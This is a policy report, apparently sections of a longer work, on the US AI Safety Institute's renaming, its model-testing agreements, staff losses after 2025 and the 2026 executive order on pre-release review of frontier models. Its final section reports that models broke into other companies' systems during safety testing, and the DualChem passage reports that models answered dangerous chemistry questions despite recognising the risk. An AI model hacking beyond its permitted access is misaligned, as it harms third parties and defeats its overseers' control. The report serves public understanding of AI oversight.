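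| Foreign governments | Align work with allied countries' institutes | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation; secure American dominance of international standards | Replaced |
| Rival countries' AI | Not listed | Compare it with American AI; look for backdoors and foreign influence | Added |

The items on discrimination and privacy come from a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). Commerce's own 2023 announcement did not mention either. "Dropped" here means only that the work was no longer one of the institute's stated tasks, since other parts of NIST could have continued some of what Lutnick left out.

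Supporters of the institute mostly sounded relieved. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carson was right about model testing, which remained a high priority. But Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, had described a somewhat broader core mission. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that her plans in March 2024 centred on reducing the risks of models and on watermarking, which helps people tell synthetic content from real. Lutnick kept the work on dangerous capabilities but left out watermarking, and he used the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

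### "Super intelligence"

The institute got its third name because Trump disliked the word "artificial". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces the rebranding to July 2025, when Trump launched his AI Action Plan and said the technology was "not artificial, it's genius". He tried out "supreme intelligence" that December. On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that all American documents would now use "super intelligence", and a State Department official passed the instruction on to diplomats.

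A week later Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", as far as the law permits. The requirement covers letters, websites, press statements, reports and policy documents, but not existing rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The order defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, so it does not change which systems any law covers. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in statute.

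By the next afternoon, NIST had changed the title of its main AI web page to *Super intelligence*, although the page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". By late October the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump's order dealt only with vocabulary and, unlike Lutnick's 2025 announcement, did not change the institute's job.

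The institute formally survives because it is still the same office in the same agency, although it has been renamed twice. Someone comparing a 2024 list of federal offices with a current one could easily conclude that it had closed.

### The testing that continued

Much of the institute's original function survived too. In July 2026, two people familiar with its work said it was still testing and researching frontier models as it had under Biden, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The institute's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions.

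OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to work with the institute on safety evaluations before Trump returned to office. On 5 May 2026 the institute announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI as well. The Commerce Department deleted the web page about the new agreements later that month. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports that neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the deletion to Reuters, and that the companies made no public statement. The deletion removed an official public description of what the companies had agreed to, but it did not itself cancel the agreements, and no one announced that the testing had ended.

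The institute's work with other agencies has grown. In November 2024 it founded a taskforce, which it chairs, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Members develop tests together and try to provoke dangerous behaviour in models, in areas such as nuclear materials, biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. The institute needs their help because much of the relevant expertise is elsewhere in government, and some of it is secret. The first members came from the Defense Department and its National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. NIST reported in a note added to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* that TRAINS had kept expanding under the institute's new name and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. That month, *US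 to evaluate upcoming models* named TRAINS as the evaluator of models under the new company agreements.

The partnership with Scale AI also produced a benchmark, though it took 20 months. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that experts selected and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains that earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests. DualChem instead uses realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, such as how to carry out a synthesis. It is meant to measure how much a model helps a novice beyond what they already know, and where the model's safeguards fail.

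Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. The models typically answered about half of the dual-use questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous.

DualChem is good evidence that the institute's work survived the handover. The idea came from Scale's contacts with the institute in its early days, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, which should keep the test useful for longer. But Scale published the results itself, while the institute was publishing very little.

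### The end of regular reports

In its first year as CAISI, the institute became known for its public reports, especially on Chinese models. It reported security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in 2026 it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine public tests in subjects such as coding, mathematics and cybersecurity.

In June 2026, administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the institute to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Trump's new order on frontier models. They expected the institute to keep testing internally and sharing its work with other agencies. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises it. Concern was growing that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological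 weapons, and a detailed public report on such abilities could conceivably help an attacker choose a model. Some officials, however, thought the new order gave another group work the institute was already doing.

The pause drew objections from both parties. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June. He argued that the reports helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and gave outside researchers something to build on (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He wanted the institute and the National Security Agency to work together, and asked officials to let the institute publish "to the extent possible".

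Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August. He objected in particular that the institute had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). Trump's own AI Action Plan had required the institute to study this subject and publish "as appropriate".

Khanna's letter also contains evidence that the institute did not stop publishing entirely after the June instruction. In July, the institute and its British counterpart published a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But the institute's regular public reports had stopped, and Congress was still asking why in August.

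### Three leaders in four months

The institute also lost two leaders in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) attributes the removal to his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall took over and resigned on 20 July.

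Khanna cited press reports that the White House had forced out both men, but the evidence is weaker for Fall. Commerce confirmed his resignation without giving a reason, and PYMNTS also reported that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman then became the institute's acting head while remaining director of NIST. The institute still had no permanent director in November.

These departures probably did more damage than the same turnover would in a larger agency. The institute has no legal power to demand models from developers, so it depends on developers trusting its staff with unreleased ones. A director who expects to leave within weeks is also in a poor position to argue with a cabinet secretary.

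### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gave the institute $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, so its regular funding did not fall after the change of president. Transformer puts the institute's total budget for 2026 at about $15 million, because it could also draw on half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

Britain's AI Security Institute, its closest counterpart, has far more money. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer, which counted the loan, wrote that the British institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* put the American budget at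 roughly one-tenth of the British one. These figures are fairly consistent, since they all imply a British budget of between $80 million and $100 million a year.

Transformer found that the safety documents accompanying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one, although all three models came from American companies. The American institute may have found problems that the companies did not publish, so this doesn't show that its testing failed. But with no findings listed, it is hard to identify anything the companies fixed because of that testing.

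### Little sign of influence

There is less evidence that the institute's effect has survived. Developers still give it access to their models, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give it more money and support, which suggests at least one large company finds it useful. But no one in the government or at the companies has to act on its findings. The British institute tests many of the same models, so companies might do much the same safety work if the American one closed.

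The government relied little on the institute in its largest intervention of 2026, the export controls on Mythos and Fable. The institute appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities. Transformer found that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The White House also did not name the institute among the agencies behind Gold Eagle, its 2026 clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

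### Closer to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that in the autumn of 2026 officials asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The institute still formally belongs to NIST. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the institute. In its statement it pointed instead to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, announced in October, and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

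Critics fear that the White House could politicise the institute's work and that officials might soften or suppress findings the technology industry dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such posts. The events of April and June support these fears, since the White House removed a director over his former employer and administration officials stopped the reports. But those events also show that the old reporting line through NIST and Commerce had not protected the institute.

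Other observers think being closer to Trump could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Its small part in the decisions on Mythos and Gold Eagle supports this view, because it had good technical staff but lacked access to the decision-makers. The British institute also offers some encouragement, because it continues to publish and to find flaws that companies acknowledge even though its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

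The British case suggests that an institute can be close to a head of government and still do open scientific work. The American arrangement is riskier because it is informal and began when the institute had an acting director and had already lost its usual freedom to publish. A permanent director and a return to regular reports would be good evidence for the hopeful reading, but by early November the institute had neither.

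### The bill to write it into law

Members of Congress have tried since 2024 to give the institute a firmer basis in law. That September, the House Science Committee approved *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Scale endorsed the bill, but it expired when that Congress ended. Jay Obernolte, who also sponsored the research resource bill, promised in February 2025 to try again, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*.

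He introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 18 June 2026, with the Democrat Valerie Foushee among the original sponsors. The committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill would require a Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would be the institute's fourth name. The 2024 bill's stated purpose included evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, but the new bill's refers only to evaluating AI systems.

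The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the current appropriation, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, Roll Call reported. He said nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer gives a more procedural explanation: House rules barred the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was then $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the institute could hire.

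At a House hearing in July, Kratsios supported giving the institute more resources. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he said that people who can test frontier models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the institute needed money to bring them in for temporary "tours of duty". His support matters because he is one of the two officials Budd had asked to let the institute publish again.

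A statute would make the institute harder to close, and greater stability might help it recruit. The statute would probably do less to prevent losses like those of 2026. The protection might also be temporary, because the section authorising the institute would end five years after enactment, according to PRIA, a service that analyses bills. Congress would then have to renew it, possibly under another president.

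*AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, lists the committee's vote on 25 June as the last action on the bill. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire, as the 2024 bill did, and its supporters will have to start again in a Congress controlled by Democrats.

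## Can a policy be reversed by losing the people who carry it out?

An AI policy depends on people who can test a model, write a technical standard or check whether an agency has obeyed a rule. If enough of them leave, the work slows or stops even though the statute, memorandum or office stays in place, and the officials who cause this may not intend it. After January 2025, the AI Safety Institute kept enough specialists to continue testing models, but other parts of the government that worked on AI lost many of theirs.

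The losses came during cuts across the whole government. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, found that the federal civilian workforce shrank by 220,000 between January and November 2025. This was the largest one-year reduction in more than 75 years, excluding the departures of temporary census workers. The group thought the administration generally had no clear plan for maintaining programmes that Congress still supported.

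### Dismissal, resignation, freeze and closure

Governments lose staff in several ways, and each tends to affect different people. Recent recruits are the easiest to dismiss, because federal employees have weaker protection during probation, typically their first year. Resignation appeals most to people who are close to retirement or have good offers elsewhere, especially if the government pays them to go. A hiring freeze prevents managers from replacing people who would have left anyway.

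Closing a unit removes a whole team, along with its contacts and working habits. A later government can restore the name and budget quickly but still has to find the people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the administration had shut a health security unit at the National Security Council and broken up teams on biological threats at two other agencies. It had also closed another biodefence office, then revived it that spring as Ebola spread in Africa. A scientist who had served under both Trump and Biden told the paper that every handover disrupts "a lot of continuity". Closures like these could weaken the testing of AI models even if the AI Safety Institute itself were left intact, because it relies on other agencies for much of its expertise in biology.

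### The hiring drive of 2023 and 2024

Biden used Executive Order 14110 to start a recruitment drive, the National AI Talent Surge, and to create a task force to run it. White House offices convened the AI and Tech Talent Task Force, and personnel and technology agencies sat on it, according to its *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). By April 2024 agencies had hired more than 150 people and planned to add over 500 in fiscal year 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Here's how the government's AI and tech hiring surge is going* (2024). Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far* reported that the total had passed 200 by July, and Lawfare put it at 250 by October.

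These totals included "AI-enabling" jobs, so some of the recruits were not AI specialists in a narrow sense. Most of the work that former officials described did not involve frontier models. Bennett reported in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* that the recruits used AI to cut waiting times at Social Security, simplify tax filing and help veterans track their medical care. Losing them therefore probably harmed the government's own use of AI more than its oversight of AI companies.

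Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who helped hire about 250 of these experts, estimated in April 2025 that about 10 percent, or some 25 people, were still in the federal government. This is one person's estimate, and she had resigned 23 days into the new administration, but other former officials also told Bennett that most of the recruits had left quickly.

### The losses of 2025

The first cuts at NIST, the institute's parent agency, were smaller than the press had expected. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported on 19 February that the agency's probationary employees were about to lose their jobs and that the institute was "gutted". Lawfare put the planned dismissals at 497, and Fortune (2025) called the institute "effectively done for". On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 people. Axios (2025) found that 42 of them worked in the offices that subsidise American chipmaking and that none were technical staff.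 One dismissed employee, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025), said that two-thirds of the chip programme's staff had gone.

Far more people then left NIST with less publicity. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) used government personnel data to show that more than 700 people left during 2025 and that the agency shrank by 17 percent. Only about 80 took the administration's main resignation offer, which let employees stop work but keep full pay for several months. NIST made no formal layoffs. After subtracting those 80 and the 73 people dismissed, more than 500 must have left in other ways, such as early retirement. Under the hiring freeze, new recruits made up no more than 2 percent of the workforce at any of the science agencies Zhang studied.

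NIST's computing laboratory lost about 89 people and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). Those figures imply that the laboratory lost nearly a quarter of its staff. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agency's computer security division, which had 95 federal employees in February 2025, lost more than 20 percent of them through resignation offers, buyouts and early retirement.

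The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defence of civilian networks, lost more people than NIST did. The administration dismissed more than 130 CISA staff in February 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Homeland Security Axes Hundreds in Trump Federal Workforce Cuts* (2025). By June about 1,000 had resigned or were on administrative leave, a CISA employee told Federal News Network (*CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships*, 2025). Utility Dive later counted at least 998 departures, including 65 people the administration had forced to transfer to other agencies.

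Estimates of CISA's overall staff loss range from under 30 percent to nearly 40. The headcounts in MeriTalk support the lower end, showing a fall of about 28 percent, from 3,300 employees in January 2025 to 2,389 in 2026. Most of the loss came in the first four months, and by May 2025 CISA had 2,540 employees.

Two units that built software for other agencies had also employed some of the AI recruits. One, the US Digital Service, had more than 200 staff in late 2024. Trump turned it into the home of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting project. DOGE dismissed about 50 of the staff on 14 February 2025, by one employee's estimate in Nextgov/FCW's *Dozens of employees at U.S. DOGE Service dismissed* (2025); Fortune (2025) put the number at about 40. Fortune also reported that some 65 of the old staff stayed on under DOGE, and that about a third of those resigned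 together on 25 February, refusing to use their skills to "compromise core government systems". On 1 March the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal property and purchasing, closed the other unit, its software consultancy 18F, cutting about 90 jobs (Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025)).

The fellowship programmes that bring new people into government also shrank. On 19 February, Trump ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had placed future leaders in agencies for two years at a time since the Carter era (Bogardus, 2025, *Trump terminates presidential fellows program*). The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, which brings in people from technology companies for about a year, had included a special AI group under Biden. It survived, but some of its fellows lost their jobs in that February's dismissals (FedScoop, *GSA announces a fresh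 cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*).

### Few of the cuts were aimed at AI

The administration's stated reasons for these cuts had almost nothing to do with AI. The official who closed 18F cited an instruction to cut "non-essential consulting", according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025). The resignation offers and the hiring freeze applied across the government. The clearest exception is that the White House removed Collin Burns from the institute over his ties to Anthropic.

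CISA was a political target, but for another reason. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Shutdown Layoffs Hit Homeland’s Cybersecurity Agency* (2025) quotes a Homeland Security official who defended a further round of layoffs that October by saying that under Biden the agency had focused on "censorship, branding and electioneering". Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with Trump's thinking, that the president associates CISA with its former director Chris Krebs, who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Democratic senator Mark Warner worried that the cuts were meant as punishment for that work, and said most of the people lost were senior career officials (Office of Sen. Warner (2026)).

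The general cuts hit AI staff hard because most of them were new. Agencies hired roughly 100 of the 250 recruits between the White House's counts of April and October 2024, so none of those 100 could have completed a year's service by mid-February 2025. Others had fixed-term appointments, which officials also ended early. A government that starts a policy late in its term will usually have to staff it with recent recruits, so a successor who dismisses the most recent hires will hit the newest policies hardest without singling them out. A court later ruled the mass dismissals of probationary staff illegal, but Zhang reports that it did not order reinstatement for many of them. Some who did get their jobs back returned only in December.

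### Effects on the work

The best-documented effect is on encryption. NIST checks that the encryption in products sold to the government meets its standards, and its last 30 checks took an average of 348 days each. David Hawes, who manages the programme, said in early 2026 that his team had cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months "in spite of" the departures, and that the backlog would be shorter without them. The delay matters because agencies are replacing older encryption that quantum computers might break. NIST's AI work may have suffered less. Kevin Stine, who runs the computing laboratory, said that critical emerging technologies and the administration's priorities would still get adequate resources, which left other work to absorb the losses.

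The effects of staff cuts at CISA are harder to establish. The agency lost some of the staff who simulate attacks on networks, and in 2026 the administration then gave it a part in building a classified system to decide which AI models need government scrutiny, according to Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*. IFP, a think tank, notes that CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after the model's release, but presents this as an example of uneven access across the government, so staffing may not have been the cause. House Democrats asked Congress's auditor in August 2026 to investigate the cuts, and conceded that "little is known" about their impact on CISA's services (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026)).

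Staff losses may also have influenced which department took the lead on AI and cybersecurity. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models gave the Treasury a prominent role, including leadership of a new clearinghouse for software flaws. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested this may be because the Treasury is "one of the few places where institutional capacity remains" (Ferren and Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*), but he offered no staffing figures. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* instead attributes the choice to the importance of protecting banks and to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's contacts with AI developers. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve had already called in bank chiefs days after Mythos appeared, which fits the CSIS account better. CSIS also thinks much of the government's cyber expertise is still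 in the departments Trump passed over. Both explanations could still be partly true.

Reviewers will be scarce whoever leads. Vinh Nguyen, Ferren's co-author, warned that if officials define the models needing review too broadly, they will exhaust the few people able to review them. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* also identifies staff capacity as a possible obstacle, because the order allows so little time for each review.

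A government can also lose capacity between elections. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that Susie Wiles coordinated the departments working on AI for eight months as Trump's chief of staff, and that her departure left the White House with a gap to fill.

### How long rebuilding takes

Staff losses can last longer than the decisions that caused them. In a hypothetical example, a testing unit of 60 people loses 30 in three months. It then starts hiring and gains a net two people a month, so it takes 15 months to return to 60. Each recruit needs 12 months after joining to become fully useful.

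| Months since hiring began | Headcount | Fully useful staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 42 | 30 |
| 12 | 54 | 30 |
| 15 | 60 | 36 |
| 21 | 60 | 48 |
| 27 | 60 | 60 |

Filling 30 vacancies at two recruits a month takes 15 months. The last two recruits then need another year to learn the job, so full capacity returns after 27 months. At month 15 every post is filled, but only 36 people are fully productive. The example slightly overstates the loss, since recruits do some work while they learn. If each did half a normal workload in the first year, the unit would be at 80 percent of its old capacity by month 15, though experienced staff would have to spend time training them.

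Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in a day, and a later president could reissue it just as fast. But the depleted unit would take more than half of a four-year term to recover, even if the president who inherited it began hiring on the first day.

CISA's own plans are consistent with a slow recovery. In March 2026 its acting director, Nick Andersen, announced plans to hire more than 300 people, about a third of the drop in its headcount. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in June that rebuilding would take roughly 12 months, possibly longer, and would begin only after the Senate confirmed a new director. The administration's budget proposal for 2027 would cut hundreds more jobs at the agency.

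### The Tech Force and the case for new people

The administration wanted technical staff of its own. In April 2025, weeks after the mass dismissals, OMB told agencies to recruit people who had built and run AI systems. The administration later created the US Tech Force, which brings early-career technologists into government. In the June 2026 order, Trump gave the federal personnel office 60 days to expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists (text in CNAS 2026). GSA also appointed 17 new Presidential Innovation Fellows in 2026, sending three to CISA and two to NIST. Brookings sees the administration's AI efforts as building on those of Biden and of Trump's first term, so the aim of making government more skilled in AI has survived.

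Hiring has not yet made up for the losses. By March 2026, the administration had hired roughly 123,000 people across the government, while more than 387,000 had left through dismissals, layoffs and buyouts (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Early-career staff cannot immediately replace the senior officials who left CISA. Recruitment may also be harder now. Deirdre Mulligan, who ran the White House's AI office under Biden, told Bennett that many people would think twice about government work after seeing how it had treated their predecessors.

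There is still a reasonable case for replacing inherited staff. Voters choose a government partly for its priorities, and a new president needs officials who will pursue them. In GSA's announcement of the new fellows, its administrator, Edward Forst, said they would advance the administration's priorities. Some inherited jobs may also be unnecessary. CISA's previous acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, said in January 2026 that "we have the staff that we need", although Andersen announced the hiring plan only two months later.

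This argument is strongest for posts that shape policy and weaker for people who test software or repair benefit systems. It also doesn't justify the early 2025 method of dismissing everyone with less than a year's service, because length of service doesn't show whether people support the new policy or do their jobs well.

Some of the lost expertise was also still used elsewhere. According to The Daily Beast, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, and Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, both went to Anthropic. There they can still influence how a leading developer handles risk. Specialists who moved to the British institute could test many of the same American models, and those who joined state governments could help write or enforce state rules. But the federal government can no longer direct their work, and an expert employed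 by an AI company cannot give the government an independent judgement of that company's models. Former officials told Bennett that agencies might have to buy the missing skills from outside firms at a higher price.

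## Why did pre-release review of AI models return in 2026?

On 2 June 2026, just over sixteen months after revoking Executive Order 14110, Trump told agencies to design a way to examine some frontier models before release. Two months earlier, Anthropic had shown that its new model, Mythos, could find and exploit software flaws. The new system is voluntary for companies, and it gives security agencies a bigger role than the AI Safety Institute.

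### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic began a limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that can find very complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it had found thousands of flaws by early June. Skilled attackers could already do this, but the model greatly reduces the time they need. An article on the legal site Mondaq also names OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a reason for the change in policy, so the government was reacting to more than one company's product.

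On 5 May the institute announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), the White House was then considering other orders, including one to bar companies from interfering with the government's use of AI.

Officials also drafted an order on frontier models that month. It would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. Trump dropped the draft on 21 May, after a reported objection from David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been his AI and crypto adviser. Twelve days later he signed a version with a limit of 30 days. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found one other notable change, the addition of the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

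### What the order says

Trump's Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up, among other things, classified benchmarks for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

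The other was a voluntary framework for developers, which works roughly as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building would be covered.
2. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

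In the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get access to the model, and the public may have to wait longer. Press accounts often describe the 30 days as a period before release, which could suggest that the public gets the model on day 31. Trump set no minimum period and did not say what should happen if officials find something alarming.

Separately, Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, later known as Gold Eagle, with AI companies and infrastructure operators. It coordinates the search for software flaws to avoid duplicate work, verifies reported flaws, and helps decide which to fix first, but finding thousands of flaws helps defenders only if someone can write and distribute the repairs.

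The order's section on frontier models ends with a promise to industry that nothing in it authorises officials to require a licence, permit or advance clearance to develop or release a model. This promise limits only what officials can do under that section. Another part of the order preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws.

The table compares the order with the duty Biden placed on developers in 2023, which the Commerce Department never turned into a final rule.

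| | Reporting duty, 2023 | Order 14409, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | The president's general authority; no specific statute cited |
| Compulsory? | Yes | No |
| Models | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold for biological models | Those above a classified level of cyber ability |
| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
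| What the government receives | Training plans, security measures and the company's own test results | Access to the model |
| Who reviews | Commerce Department | The NSA sets the threshold; it designs the framework with the Treasury, CISA and developers |
| What is public | The thresholds, but not the companies' reports | Neither the benchmarks nor the threshold; framework still unpublished in October 2026 |

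Officials can learn more from using a model than from reading its developer's test results. A threshold based on ability also makes more sense than one based on computing power, since developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing power. But the 2023 duty applied from the time a developer planned a training run, and it covered dangers that the 2026 order leaves out. The new order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking, although the institute could still test such a model under its own agreements.

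Four weeks before the order, the institute announced three agreements to evaluate frontier models before deployment. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) overlooked these agreements when it called the order the administration's first direct engagement with such evaluations.

### How voluntary it is

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, instead of launching it openly as planned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch.

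Adam Conner recounts these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every other developer and that the framework is voluntary in name only. He also calls the controls a stark contradiction of the order's clause on licensing.

The contradiction is legally weaker than Conner suggests, because the clause does not forbid officials to use export controls, which rest on powers Congress granted separately. His point about pressure is stronger. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate, but Altman's reaction shows that the company would have preferred to launch openly, and it had just seen a competitor lose access to its market. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration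 might have done the same. His larger objection is that nobody outside the executive branch can check how it uses such power, and that this administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic.

### Whether anyone has used the framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went over the finished version with a larger group of companies, including Nvidia. Before that meeting, Semafor reported that the leading developers had not yet seen the details, so the draft they commented on may have changed afterwards.

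The order required the benchmarks to be kept secret, but not the framework. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House had decided to share the framework only with participating companies. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner listed which models it covers as an open question. He also asked whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a practical question for the European Union, which had requested access to Mythos.

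The government was reviewing models before release by June, but there is no public confirmation that any developer has submitted one under the finished framework. GPT-5.6 is the best-documented case, and OpenAI released it broadly more than three weeks before the framework was ready. Companies may have used the framework confidentially since then. Semafor reported that officials expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If it does, developers might notice little difference.

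The secrecy is a bigger problem for companies outside the group. A small developer cannot tell whether its next model will be covered, or what it would be agreeing to if it volunteered. Nolan (2026), in *Fortune*'s AI newsletter, reported critics' warning that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that normally has little in common with Conner, also objected to the hidden criteria and the unnamed "trusted partners". Officials have a good reason to hide the benchmark questions, since developers could train models to pass them or attackers could learn from them. They have a less obvious reason to hide the confidentiality rules or the procedure for submitting a model.

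### The companies' pact of September 2026

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that one of their models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. These disclosures drew more attention to a different danger, that a model might use its cyber abilities without permission. The June order's tests of cyber ability would not show whether a model is likely to do so.

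In late September, after meeting Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft did not sign. Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop the models from hacking into other systems. They also promised independent audits and a board committee to review progress.

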